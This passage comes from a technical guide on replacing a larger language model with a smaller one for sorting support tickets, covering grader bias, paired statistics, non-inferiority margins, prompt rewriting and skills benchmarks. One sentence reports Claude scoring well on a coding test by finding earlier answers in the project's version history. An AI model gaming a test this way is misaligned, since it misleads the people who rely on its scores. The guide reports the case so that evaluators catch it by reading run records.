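Suppose a model grades the sorted tickets, passing 95% of right answers and failing 70% of wrong ones. If the larger model is right 92% of the time, it scores 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.30, or 89.8%. If the smaller model is right 89% of the time, it scores 87.9%. The measured gap is about 2 points when the true gap is 3, even though the grader treats both models alike. If the company compares this raw gap with its margin, it will be too lenient toward the smaller model.

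The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between the models. If the grader marks only 50% of the smaller model's wrong answers as wrong, perhaps because they sound more confident, the smaller model scores 90.1% and appears to be slightly ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. On biology questions, one grader did little better than guessing on one model's answers and a good deal better on another's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate of the gap with the wrong sign. The check against people therefore has to cover each model's answers separately.

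These checks need a lot of labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, which is still too wide to judge a gap of 3 points. It is better to have a program do the grading when it can, as it can for sorting.

### Running both models

Both models should answer the same tickets with their production settings. The prompt needs attention first, because the same prompt can affect two models differently. The speaker in the Sozai transcript describes a tool that one version of Claude Opus used far too rarely and the next version used far too often, with exactly the same prompt. The smaller model's first result with the larger model's prompt is therefore only a starting point.

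If a ticket fails because of the connection or the software, the company should rerun it rather than count it as wrong. Somebody should also read the full record of a sample of runs, including the successful ones. Sozai describes a case where Claude did very well on a coding test because it had found the answers from earlier attempts in the project's version history.

A model may give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise this creates from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. When two models were compared on the same questions, the noise from varying answers was typically larger. Teams can average it away by running each question several times, but only more questions reduce the other kind. With one run of each model on a coding test of 164 problems, a question-by-question comparison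 can reliably detect differences as small as about 8 points. Enough repeated runs lower that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller calculates how much repeating each question helps. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four halve it, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Each question's score is then the average of its answers, because answers to the same ticket aren't independent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the randomness setting) just to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

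Before relying on this setup, the company can check that it measures gaps correctly. It compares the larger model with itself on the same tickets, which should show a gap near zero, and then with a version whose prompt lacks the category definitions, which should do clearly worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) recommends both kinds of check. In its own check with known losses, the measurements had the right direction and order, but the predicted sizes were off by about a factor of two.

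### The size of the gap, and how sure to be of it

These are the results for the 600 tickets, with one answer from each model per ticket.

| | Smaller model right | Smaller model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model right | 510 | 42 | 552 |
| Larger model wrong | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Total | 534 | 66 | 600 |

The larger model is right on 552 of the 600 tickets, or 92%, and the smaller one on 534, or 89%, a gap of 3.0 points. A different draw of 600 tickets would have given a somewhat different gap, and the company needs to know how much it could vary.

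Let b be the number of tickets that only the larger model got right (42), c the number that only the smaller one got right (24), and n the total. Then

loss = (b − c) / n = 18 / 600 = 0.030

standard error = √( ((b + c)/n − loss²) / n ) = √( (0.110 − 0.0009) / 600 ) = 0.0135

The 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smaller model is almost certainly worse, but we can't tell from the data whether it is barely worse or so much worse that the loss outweighs the saving.

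This calculation is paired, meaning it compares the two models ticket by ticket. An unpaired calculation uses only the two percentages, as if each model had answered its own set of 600 tickets. Its standard error is √( (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 600 ), or 0.0169, and its interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. That interval includes zero, so the company couldn't conclude from it that the larger model was better. The unpaired method is less precise because it treats differences in ticket difficulty as noise. Some tickets are hard for both models and most are easy for both, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. Without pairing, the company would need 57% more tickets to get the same precision.

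McNemar's test uses the same table to check whether the models differ at all. It ignores the tickets on which both succeed or both fail. If the models were equally good, each of the other 66 tickets would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 17² / 66 = 4.4, and equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 24 about 4% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the test for detecting when changes that make a model cheaper to run have also made it worse.

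McNemar's test checks whether the two models differ, but a cheaper model will usually be a little worse, and the company needs to know whether it is too much worse. With too few tickets, the test can also miss a real difference. Had the company tried only 100 tickets and found the same pattern, 7 against 4, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. That result would not justify switching. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result fits both equal performance and too little data. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that in no case had the researchers stated in advance how big a difference they would tolerate.

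### Setting a margin

A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of quality that the owner of the task will accept. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the owner must set it before seeing the data, as regulators also require in clinical non-inferiority trials. Otherwise the owner can too easily choose a margin that accepts whatever loss was measured. The smaller model passes if the whole interval for the loss lies below the margin.

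The ticket company sets its margin at 5 points because the saving disappears at a loss of 5.2 points. This is the loosest margin that makes sense, since the company would save only a tenth of a cent per ticket at a loss of 5 points.

The smaller model doesn't pass. Its average loss of 3.0 points is inside the margin, but the interval reaches 5.6. The less strict 90% interval that some researchers use reaches 5.2, which is still too high. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports similar near misses. It set a margin of 3 points on 542 coding tasks to test whether quantised versions of a model were good enough. The medium-sized version passed clearly, while a smaller and a larger one narrowly missed, with p-values of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The experimenters also checked that their verdicts were the same for any margin from 2.6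 to 3.1 points, which is an easy way to show that a result doesn't depend on the exact margin.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the smaller model is unacceptable. The test may just have been too small. The company can work out how many tickets it needs by adapting a formula that Miller gives for planning evaluations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired difference) / (margin − true loss)²

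The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so an acceptable model passes four times out of five. The variance, 0.1091, is the one used in the standard error above. If the true loss is 3 points, the distance to the margin is 2 points, and n = 7.85 × 0.1091 / 0.02², or about 2,140 tickets. With only 600 tickets, a model whose true loss was 3 points would pass about one time in three.

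Only the tickets on which the two models disagree need labels, so people would have to read about 240 to 320 of the 2,140.

The number of tickets needed depends heavily on the true loss. If the loss were 4 points, the company would need about 8,500 tickets, and the number needed grows without limit as the loss approaches the margin. If the loss were 1 point, the company would need only about 540, provided the models disagreed as often as before. So it may take less work to improve the smaller model than to measure its loss more precisely.

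The company shouldn't check the interval after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good, unless it uses a stopping rule designed for repeated checks, because each check is another chance of a lucky result. With the rule in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), comparisons between models more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the data, while those between models less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it.

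The table also shows that the switch would misroute 42 tickets that are now routed correctly and fix 24 that are now misrouted. About one ticket in nine would therefore change between right and wrong, which the 3-point average doesn't show. Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 public comparisons, where the share of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. The models still differed on individual questions in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores.

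### Slices

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as a language, a product or a rare category. The company should score the important slices separately. Battery reports make up 2% of tickets, so a smaller model could send every one of these fire hazards to the wrong team, lose at most 2 points on its average score, and still pass a 5-point margin.

In the random 600, the larger model sorts 11 of the 12 battery reports correctly and the smaller one 8. They differ on three reports, and the larger model is right on all three. If the models were equally good, three differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance, so the company can't conclude anything from this result. On the extra 200 reports, the larger model is right on 184 (92%) and the smaller one on 144 (72%). The larger model alone is right on 44 and the smaller one alone on 4, so the loss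 is 20 points, with an interval of about 14 to 26.

The company should not simply pool these 200 tickets with the 600. That would give a loss of 7.25 points, but for a mix of tickets the company doesn't receive. It can report the two results separately, or weight each group by its real share of tickets.

If a team checks enough slices, some will look bad by chance. With 20 slices and a 5% threshold, the team should expect one false alarm even if the models are equally good. It is better to choose a few slices in advance, based on how much harm an error would do, and set a separate margin for each. Other slices that look bad are worth testing again on fresh tickets. For battery reports, the company might require no measurable loss and keep those tickets on the larger model if the smaller one doesn't meet that standard.

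### Why the smaller model fails

Someone has to read the failures, not just count them, to work out how to close the gap. The 42 tickets that only the larger model got right come first, since a model can do them. The 24 that both models got wrong are also worth reading, mainly to find wrong labels and unclear categories.

Automatic checks won't measure this gap, because wrong outputs can pass them. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), models translated problems into formal languages that a computer can run. Of 1,495 wrong outputs, 82.3% ran without error but had the wrong meaning. A misrouted ticket usually passes automatic checks too, because the answer is a valid category name.

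A reader can guess at the cause of a failure and then test the guess by changing one thing and running the ticket again. This is more reliable than asking the smaller model why it went wrong, since it may give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. The company's 42 tickets might divide up like this:

| Cause | Example | Quick test | Tickets | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model doesn't know that a product name refers to a battery pack | Add one line describing the product | 9 | Put the facts in the prompt |
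| Misread instruction | Faulty goods go to refunds, though the rules say repairs first | Restate the rule with an example | 14 | Clearer instructions and examples |
| Broken format | The right category appears inside a polite paragraph | Read the answer by eye | 6 | Instructions, a fixed output form, or training on examples |
| Lost thread | In a long exchange, the model sorts the first complaint instead of the latest | Cut the ticket down to the last message | 5 | Shorter inputs or smaller steps |
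| Faulty reasoning | A refund arrived, the replacement then failed, and the model can't tell which problem is still open | Supply every fact and ask for step-by-step reasoning | 8 | Training, or passing the case to the larger model |

The tests can't always separate one cause from another. If adding a product description fixes a ticket, the cause was probably a missing fact, but a longer prompt can also help by accident. Running the changed version several times, and trying the same change on a few tickets the model already got right, reduces the risk of naming the wrong cause.

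The division matters because some failures are much easier to fix than others. In this example, 20 of the 42 failures are misread instructions or broken formats, which are habits and usually the easiest to fix. The net gap is 18 tickets, so if better instructions fixed all 20 and broke nothing else, the smaller model would match the larger one on average. Instructions that fix some tickets often break others, though, so the company has to rerun every ticket after each change. A company that fixes only the format may also think it has taught the model more than it has. Evaluatingevals suggests that some of the gains in SkillsBench may have come from better-formatted output rather than better understanding.

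## Closing the gap with instructions and examples

The smaller model got 42 tickets wrong that the larger model sorted correctly. In 20 of these, it misread an instruction or put its answer in the wrong format. A better prompt is the obvious thing to try for those errors.

### What the old prompt leaves out

The company wrote its prompt for the larger model and stopped editing when the answers were good, so the prompt leaves out any rule the larger model inferred without being told. For example, the company's policy is to offer a repair before a refund, which the larger model may have inferred from seeing "repairs" in the list of categories. The smaller model labels a customer's request for money back as "refunds".

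Swapping models can also expose mistakes in the existing instructions and tools. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes how engineers at the software company Funnel randomly assigned an internal data agent's tasks to either Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. GLM answered each call in 7.8 seconds on average, against 18.1 for Opus, but it made 66% more tool calls and took 14% longer to finish a task. In one case, a tool showed only a 20-row preview of its results, and GLM kept running the same query, trying to get more rows. Some saved instructions also referred to database tables that didn't exist. Opus had worked around most of these faults, so nobody had needed to fix them.

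A prompt can also work poorly with a stronger model. In the Anthropic blog post *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) added one outdated prompting practice to each of six copies of a clean customer support prompt, then moved them from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5.5. One copy had two contradictory refund rules, and Opus 5.5 withheld four refunds that were due while it asked customers to confirm. Another included an instruction to reason in a scratchpad, and on three tickets Opus 5.5 wrote an action into its reasoning but never carried it out. An automated clean-up of the six prompts raised accuracy by about 2 points and cut costs by a further 9%.

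Martin's advice to delete scratchpads and step-by-step procedures is for the strongest models. A smaller model may still need them, since telling models to reason step by step improved reasoning in 14 of the 16 open models that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Rewriting the prompt from the failures

The company needs three separate groups of tickets for this. It splits 400 of the tickets it set aside earlier into 250 working tickets, whose failures people read, and 150 check tickets, which people only score. The third group is a fresh set of 600 for the final test, because people have already read the failures in the original 600.

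The smaller model gets 27 of the 250 working tickets wrong, and the larger model is right on 17 of those. Somebody reads the 17, groups them by cause, and writes a rule that would have settled each group. Each rule should cover a type of ticket, such as "Faulty items go to repairs, even if the customer asks for money back", because a rule about one customer's kettle won't help with next month's tickets.

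The original prompt was short:

> Sort this support message into the right category: billing, refunds, repairs, shipping or safety. If it isn't clear, ask the customer.

After the rewrite, it looks like this (with three of its eight examples):

> Choose the category for the customer's latest unsolved problem. Ignore problems that the message says are already solved.
>
> safety: heat, smoke, swelling or a burning smell from any product. This overrides every other category.
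> repairs: any other faulty item, even if the customer asks for money back.
> refunds: money back for an item that works, or a promised refund that hasn't arrived.
> billing: charges, invoices and payment methods.
> shipping: late, lost or misdelivered parcels.
> ask: the message doesn't say what the problem is.
>
> VoltPak and TravelCell are battery packs.
>
> Reply with one category name in lower case and nothing else.
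>
> "The refund came, thanks, but now the replacement won't switch on" → repairs
> "My VoltPak arrived two days late and it's too hot to hold" → safety
> "It's still not right. Please sort it out" → ask

The new prompt defines each category by how it differs from similar ones, specifies what to do when two categories apply, adds a missing fact about two products, and treats "ask" as an answer like any other. The old prompt told the model to ask the customer, which could lead it to write a question where the software expects a single word.

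The examples are the larger model's answers on working tickets, limited to those that match a person's label, since the smaller model could learn the wrong rule from a wrong answer. Tickets near the border between two categories are the most useful, because the smaller model already gets the easy ones right. It also helps to spread the examples across the categories, because if five of the eight were repairs, the smaller model might choose "repairs" too often.

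After each change the company reruns both groups of tickets.

| Round | Change | Working tickets right (of 250) | Check tickets right (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original prompt | 223 | 133 |
| 1 | Category rules, product facts, format line | 233 | 136 |
| 2 | Eight examples | 236 | 137 |
| 3 | Eleven more rules, each for one or two tickets | 240 | 136 |

The company should stop at round 2. In round 3 the score kept rising on the working tickets but not on the check tickets, so the extra rules were probably fitting quirks of the tickets that somebody had read. A difference of one check ticket means nothing by itself, but round 3 gave no reason to use a longer prompt.

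Suppose that on the 600 fresh tickets the larger model, with its old prompt, is again right on 552, and the smaller model, with the round 2 prompt, is right on 543, or 90.5%. Only the larger model is right on 33 tickets, and only the smaller model is right on 24. The loss is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 4.0. The whole interval is below the 5-point margin, so the smaller model now passes.

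The smaller model is also cheaper. If its input tokens cost $0.40 per million and the rewrite adds 1,000 tokens, each call costs 0.44 cents instead of 0.4. Repair costs fall from 5.5 cents per ticket to 4.75, so sorting a ticket costs 5.2 cents in total, compared with 7.0 for the larger model. The rewrite therefore increases the saving per ticket from 1.1 cents to 1.8.

It is worth trying the new prompt on the larger model too. If the larger model then gets 555 tickets right, repair costs fall by 0.25 cents per ticket. But the extra 1,000 tokens cost 0.4 cents per ticket at the full price of $4 per million input tokens, so the old prompt is cheaper overall. Prompt caching could make the new one cheaper.

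Suppose the new safety rule lifts the smaller model from 72% to 82% on 200 fresh battery reports, while the larger model stays at 92%. The company asked for no measurable loss on these tickets, so it can't move them to the smaller model yet.

### Letting a model search for the prompt

A strong model can read failures and write rules. Automatic prompt search repeats the rewriting in a loop. GEPA, a method released in 2025, is worth looking at because it keeps more than one candidate prompt as it searches.

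The program starts with a pool containing only the current prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, runs the smaller model with it on a handful of practice tickets, and records the answers with a written note on what was wrong with each. A stronger model reads this record and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tickets, the program scores it on a larger set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score.

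The choice of which prompt to work on next matters most. GEPA draws from the prompts that have the top score on at least one ticket, so it can keep a prompt that does poorly overall but contains the one rule that gets battery reports right. Always continuing from the prompt with the best average would discard that prompt. GEPA can also merge two of the prompts it keeps. The written notes matter too, because a score of 89% shows only that something is wrong, and the stronger model needs a note such as "the customer's refund had already arrived" to know what to fix.

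Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now has a command that searches over the model and the effort setting as well as the prompt. It splits an evaluation into training and test tickets, proposes changes, reads the training tickets that fail, and scores only the final version on the test tickets. Martin ran it on a customer support benchmark, starting from Opus 4.8 at high effort. The search first moved to Opus 5 at low effort with a cleaned-up prompt, which got 98.9% on the training tickets at 2.6 cents each. It then tried the smaller Sonnet 5 at low effort, which cut the cost to 1 cent per ticket but lowered accuracy to 88.9%. After Claude read the failures and added routing rules and a cross-reference to the refund cap, Sonnet 5's accuracy returned to 98.9% at the same cost.

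This is very close to the ticket company's situation, and the 10-point recovery came from a few added rules. But the training score overstates the result, because Claude wrote those rules to fix those same tickets. On 14 test tickets not used in the search, the final setup scored 90.5%, against 78.6% for the original, at about a fifth of the cost. That 12-point lead is equivalent to fewer than two tickets, and it compares a tuned Sonnet 5 with an untuned Opus 4.8. Martin gives no test score for Opus 5 with its cleaned-up prompt, which would show how much quality, if any, was lost by moving to the smaller model.

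A search can try hundreds of prompts, so it can overfit much faster than a person can. The final test therefore needs many more than 14 tickets. Kang and Mikolajczyk, who studied support agents built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, held back 24 of their 104 queries, which is better but still few. The ticket company has months of old tickets, so it can hold back many more.

### What skills add: the SkillsBench results

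A longer job than sorting tickets may need more than a page of rules. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools) can use skills instead. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was the first large test of whether skills help.

The February version covers 84 tasks in 11 fields. Each task has instructions written by a person, a sealed computing environment, and a program that marks the result pass or fail. The agents attempted each task under three conditions: with no skill, with a curated skill supplied by the task's contributor, and with no skill but an instruction to write down the relevant procedure before starting. Li and colleagues tested seven models, each in its developer's agent software, and aimed for five attempts per task, which produced 7,308 valid runs.

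| Model | No skills (%) | Curated skills (%) | Gain (points) | Self-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3 | 48.7 | 17.4 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 45.3 | 23.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 44.7 | 14.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 13.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6 | 41.2 | 13.6 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 31.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
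| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 27.7 | 16.7 | 11.0 |

Curated skills helped every model, by 16.2 points on average. Skills that the models wrote themselves lowered the average by 1.3 points across the five models tested with them. GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points, and only Opus 4.6 improved, gaining 1.4 points.

The gains varied widely between tasks. A task on counting coins in a video game went from 2.9% to 88.6%, while software engineering tasks gained only 4.5 points on average. Skills made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks, including a drop of 39.3 points on merging several category trees. Li and colleagues suspect that a skill can conflict with a method the model already uses well, or complicate a job it could do without help. Anyone moving a task therefore has reason to test it with and without each skill, and to drop the skills that lower the score.

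In the paper's results, skills raised the pass rates of all the models, but there is no sign that they reliably help smaller models catch up with larger ones. The paper does find that a smaller model with skills can beat a larger one without them. Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of tasks with skills, and Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without. But the larger model can be given the same skills, and with them Opus 4.5 passed 45.3%. Skills therefore widened the gap between these two models from 11.0 points to 17.6. They narrowed Haiku's gap to Opus 4.6 from 19.6 points to 16.8, and its gap to Sonnet 4.5 from 6.3 to 4.1.

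Li and colleagues' comparison still matters to a company whose current product is good enough. If the larger model does an acceptable job without a skill, and the smaller one does it as well with a skill for less money, the company can switch. But this doesn't show that the smaller model has become as capable as the larger one.

Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro both with and without skills. It used 2.3 times as many input tokens per task, apparently making up for weaker reasoning by trying more things, but its price per token was a quarter of Pro's, so a task cost $0.55, compared with $0.98 for Pro.

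It is less clear how far the gains carry over to ordinary work. evaluatingevals found that the people who wrote the tasks also wrote the matching skills. Li and colleagues banned solutions and task-specific details from the skills, and ran automatic checks for leaks. Even so, one skill for comparing investment funds' holdings had a script for the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. It didn't contain the answer, but a company's agent will rarely have a skill that fits its task so closely. The reviewers think the average gain may be an upper bound, and suggest having someone who hasn't seen the full task write the skill.

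*SkillBuffBench* (2026) raises a similar objection, that nearly all the evidence comes from giving an agent the right skill by hand. It compares agents with no skill, agents with a hand-picked skill, and agents that have to choose from the installed library, testing several models in each of four kinds of agent software. This should show how much of the gain remains when the agent has to find the skill itself.

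In a later version of SkillsBench, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain of 16.6 points was almost the same as before, on a wider range of models. Results got worse on 13 tasks, and skills the models wrote themselves again fell below the baseline. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, though. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared its 87 tasks from version 1.1 with an earlier set of 86 and found that only 79 were in both, and that the instructions, skills or environments had changed for some of those.

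### When the stronger model writes for the weaker one

SkillsBench had each model write skills for itself. There is less evidence on whether a larger model can write them for a smaller one, which is what someone moving a task wants to know.

Li and colleagues looked at why the self-written skills failed. Some models identified a need for specialist knowledge but wrote vague advice, such as to use a common data-processing library, without giving the commands. On manufacturing and finance tasks, models often failed to identify the need at all. In both cases the model wrote the skill before attempting the task, so it had no failures to learn from. In Martin's experiment, Claude could read the failing tickets, and it wrote specific rules. I suspect that seeing failures matters at least as much as the strength of the model writing the skill, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

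In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, engineers asked Claude to rewrite the policies that guide a telecom support agent, telling it that a faster, non-flagship model would follow them. The reported result was a 22% boost for GPT-5-mini. The agent's tasks and tools did not change, so the improvement came from the wording.

Weaker models seem to be poor at writing reusable notes, or skills, for themselves. *ContinualSkillBench* gave agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, ordered by difficulty, so that a skill from an early task could help on a later one. The less capable models built larger, more fragmented collections of skills that each fitted a single task. Explicit skills helped on some tasks, mainly those that needed a reusable procedure or a precise output. On average, though, agents did about as well when they just kept their earlier work and the feedback on it in the prompt. This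 is some evidence for using plain worked examples, which are also much easier to write.

The larger model's examples can vary with each input. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, the teacher does a small share of the tasks, the system stores what it did, and a cheaper student does the rest. At each step, the system finds the teacher's most relevant examples and adds them to the student's prompt. For the ticket company, this would mean finding the few correctly sorted old tickets most similar to the new one. This approach suits tasks with many rare categories, where a fixed list of eight examples can't cover them all.

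Retrieval isn't certain to beat a fixed prompt. In preliminary results for ContinualSkillBench, agents that looked up records of their own past attempts did worse than agents that kept the earlier work in context. Those records didn't come from a stronger model, so the two findings don't conflict, but the company should test retrieval against its eight fixed examples before building a full retrieval system.

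### A banking agent at 7% of the inference cost

Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, starts from the observation that the same prompt can lead to different failures in different models. Using a benchmark of banking tasks, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model separately and compared three budget settings, scoring each on held-out tasks and counting the inference cost of the whole run. In one configuration, the smaller model also passed difficult situations to a larger one.

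The 7% in the title is a share of inference cost, which is only part of what a company pays. If the ticket company cut the price of a call from the larger model's 3 cents to 7% of that, or 0.21 cents, and the error rate stayed at 8%, a sorted ticket would cost 4.2 cents. That is 40% less than the present 7.0 cents, not 93% less, because repairs would still cost 4.0 cents per ticket.

Nambiar's figures also leave out developer time. At a saving of 2.8 cents per ticket, it takes about 180,000 tickets to earn back $5,000 of an engineer's time. That is five weeks at 5,000 tickets a day, or a year at 500. The company has to repeat the work whenever it changes models, because the instructions are written to correct one model's failures.

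The method needs a reliable way to tell a successful run from a failed one. A bank can often check its records to see whether a transfer went through, and the ticket company can use its labels. A team that drafts letters or summaries would first have to build a trustworthy grader.

The setup in which the smaller model passes hard cases to the larger one needs separate treatment, because its success rate combines the work of both models and doesn't measure how much the smaller model improved from better instructions alone.

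### How much instruction a small model can use

Long prompts add to the cost of every call, but for short tasks, cost rarely limits prompt length. An extra 1,000 tokens cost 0.04 cents on the ticket company's smaller model, and a repair costs 50 cents, so the extra tokens pay for themselves if they prevent one error per 1,250 tickets. A 10,000-token manual would double the price of the call and would have to cut the error rate by 0.8 percentage points to pay for itself. Long prompts cost more for agents, because a model that takes 20 steps processes the manual 20 times.

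Caching removes much of this cost if the prompt is laid out for it. Martin explains that on Anthropic's platform, the cached part must match exactly from the first character, so the rules and examples should come first and the ticket last. A date or ticket number at the top would break the match. The cache lasts five minutes by default, which is long enough for a company that gets a ticket every 17 seconds. Each cache works with only one model, so switching models means paying to fill it again.

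Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the list grows, and smaller models tend to start missing them sooner. Suppose a model follows any one rule 98% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It follows all of 10 rules 82% of the time, and all of 30 only 55% of the time. A stronger model that follows each rule 99.5% of the time follows all 30 in 86% of cases. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how a small difference per rule can become a large one per task. Ticket sorting is less affected, since only a rule or two applies to each message. The risk there is that the model applies a rule to a ticket it wasn't meant for.

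SkillsBench shows a similar pattern. Tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, and tasks with four or more gained 5.9. Detailed skills raised results by 18.8 points, while the most exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9. However, these comparisons are between different tasks. The exhaustive skills were also tested in only 140 runs, on tasks that models already passed about 43% of the time without help, which left less room for improvement. A proper test would compare a short skill and a long one on the same task.

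The ticket company can run that test on its own prompt by deleting one rule at a time and rescoring the check tickets. With only 150 tickets, most deletions will make no visible difference, and in those cases the shorter prompt is better. The exception is a rule for something rare and dangerous, such as the one on overheating batteries, which the company should score on the separate battery reports.

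Some failures will survive every rewrite. In the ticket example these are mostly the cases of lost thread and faulty reasoning.

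## Reshaping the task to fit the smaller model

If a better prompt doesn't fix the smaller model's errors on some tickets, the company can make each question easier or pass some of those tickets to the larger model.

### Giving the smaller model less to do

Narrowing the scope means giving the smaller model only part of the work. This helps when its failures fall in a group of inputs that are recognisable in advance. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* gives the example of an insurer that uses Haiku to tag and triage documents, and a much stronger model to help an adjuster evaluate the claim.

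The best rule for dividing tickets between the models is one that a program can apply before any model reads the ticket. In five of the 42 original failures, the smaller model lost track of a long exchange. If 4% of tickets have more than six messages, sending them all to the larger model adds about 0.1 cents to the average cost per ticket. If that prevents all five errors, it saves 0.4 cents per ticket in repairs.

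A boundary that depends on meaning is harder to draw. The company wants the larger model to handle battery reports, so the smaller model has to recognise them first. It can do this by answering whether a message mentions heat, smoke, swelling or a burning smell, which is easier than choosing among six categories. Suppose the smaller model answers yes on 98% of battery reports and 3% of other tickets. Just under 5% of tickets then go to the larger model, at an overall cost of 0.15 cents per ticket, and about 90% of battery reports reach the right team, compared with 82% under the new prompt alone. The screen will miss some reports, and the company has to measure how many on its separate battery tickets.

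Lehrburger (2026) argues in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* that teams with rising bills should improve the software around their models instead of downgrading the models or using AI for less. That is good advice where caching and lower effort settings reduce the cost enough. It is less convincing for simple work that a smaller model does equally well, and Anthropic, which published the guide, sells the larger models.

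### Splitting one call into several

Splitting a job into several calls helps when the smaller model loses track or reasons badly, because it has less to handle in each call. The ticket sorter could use three calls. The first lists the problems in the message, the second marks which are already solved, and the third picks a category for the latest unsolved one.

The catch is that errors build up over the steps, as they do over a long list of rules. If they are independent, three steps that are each right 97% of the time give:

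0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.913

With the old prompt, the smaller model sorts 89% of tickets correctly in one call, so this chain gains 2.3 points. If each step were right only 96% of the time, the chain would be right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than the single call. Ten steps, each right 97% of the time, would give 74%.

Three calls cost 1.2 cents per ticket instead of 0.4. The 2.3-point improvement saves about 1.1 cents in repairs, so the company gains only about 0.3 cents per ticket. Sorting also takes about three times as long.

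Checking the answers between steps makes the chain more accurate. A program can confirm that each listed problem quotes words from the ticket, or that the second call marked every problem on the list. Suppose such checks catch two thirds of the wrong answers and a retry fixes half of those. The error rate per step falls from 3% to 2%, and the chain is right 94% of the time. But many wrong answers pass such checks, so the company should measure the catch rate. A step can also drop a detail that a later one needs, such as a passing remark that the battery felt warm. Sending the original ticket with every call prevents this but uses more input tokens.

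Another way to split a job is to ask several yes-or-no questions separately. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) studied how models score conversations in which Khan Academy's high-school students explain their maths. Each model judged one criterion at a time as met or not met, using notes and examples for that criterion. Haiku 4.5 agreed with the majority of three human raters on 91.7% of 2,100 decisions, and Opus 4.6 on 92.9%. The split may not be why the gap is small, because Burleigh didn't test an undivided version of the task.

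### Fixing the form of the answer

In six of the 42 failures, the sorter chose the right category but wrote it in the wrong format. Many model providers let a developer specify the format in advance. At each token, the software then rules out every choice that would break the format, so the sorter can produce only one of the six category names. This adds almost no overhead and eliminates these format errors.

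Restricting the model to a list of permitted answers doesn't make its answer right, and the list has to include "ask". The order of the fields matters too, because a model writes from start to finish and can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. Burleigh's format required up to 25 words of reasoning, then the judgement, then a confidence score, and numbered the field names to keep them in that order.

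A system can also use the form of an answer to decide when to escalate to a stronger model. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe one in which a cheap model writes descriptions of images and a stronger one redoes any that lack enough structure. On a benchmark, 116 of 120 descriptions passed, and in practice 5 to 10% of images needed the stronger model. This check catches garbled or incomplete answers, but not a well-structured description of the wrong object.

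### Supplying facts and calculations

Nine of the 42 failures came from missing facts, and a smaller model is likely to lack obscure ones. Retrieval can supply facts as well as worked examples. For each ticket, a program could look up the product in the catalogue and add its description to the prompt, which costs 0.02 cents for an extra 500 tokens. If the search finds the right entry 80% of the time and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time, retrieval fixes six or seven of the nine tickets and saves about half a cent per ticket in repairs.

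The new prompt includes two product facts, so the company already has part of that gain. Retrieval is more useful when the catalogue is too long to fit in the prompt. It fails when a customer describes a product vaguely, such as "the little charger thing", or when the search returns a different product with a similar name. In the second case, the model may follow the wrong entry on a ticket it would have sorted correctly without retrieval.

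Calculators and database queries are more reliable than a small model for arithmetic and for facts that change. A calculator can count the days to determine whether a refund is overdue, and a query to the payments system can show whether it has arrived. But the model has to decide to use the tool, give it the right order number and read the result correctly. If it does each of these 95% of the time, all three succeed about 86% of the time. The model also has to process the prompt again after each tool result, which roughly doubles the price of a sorting call.

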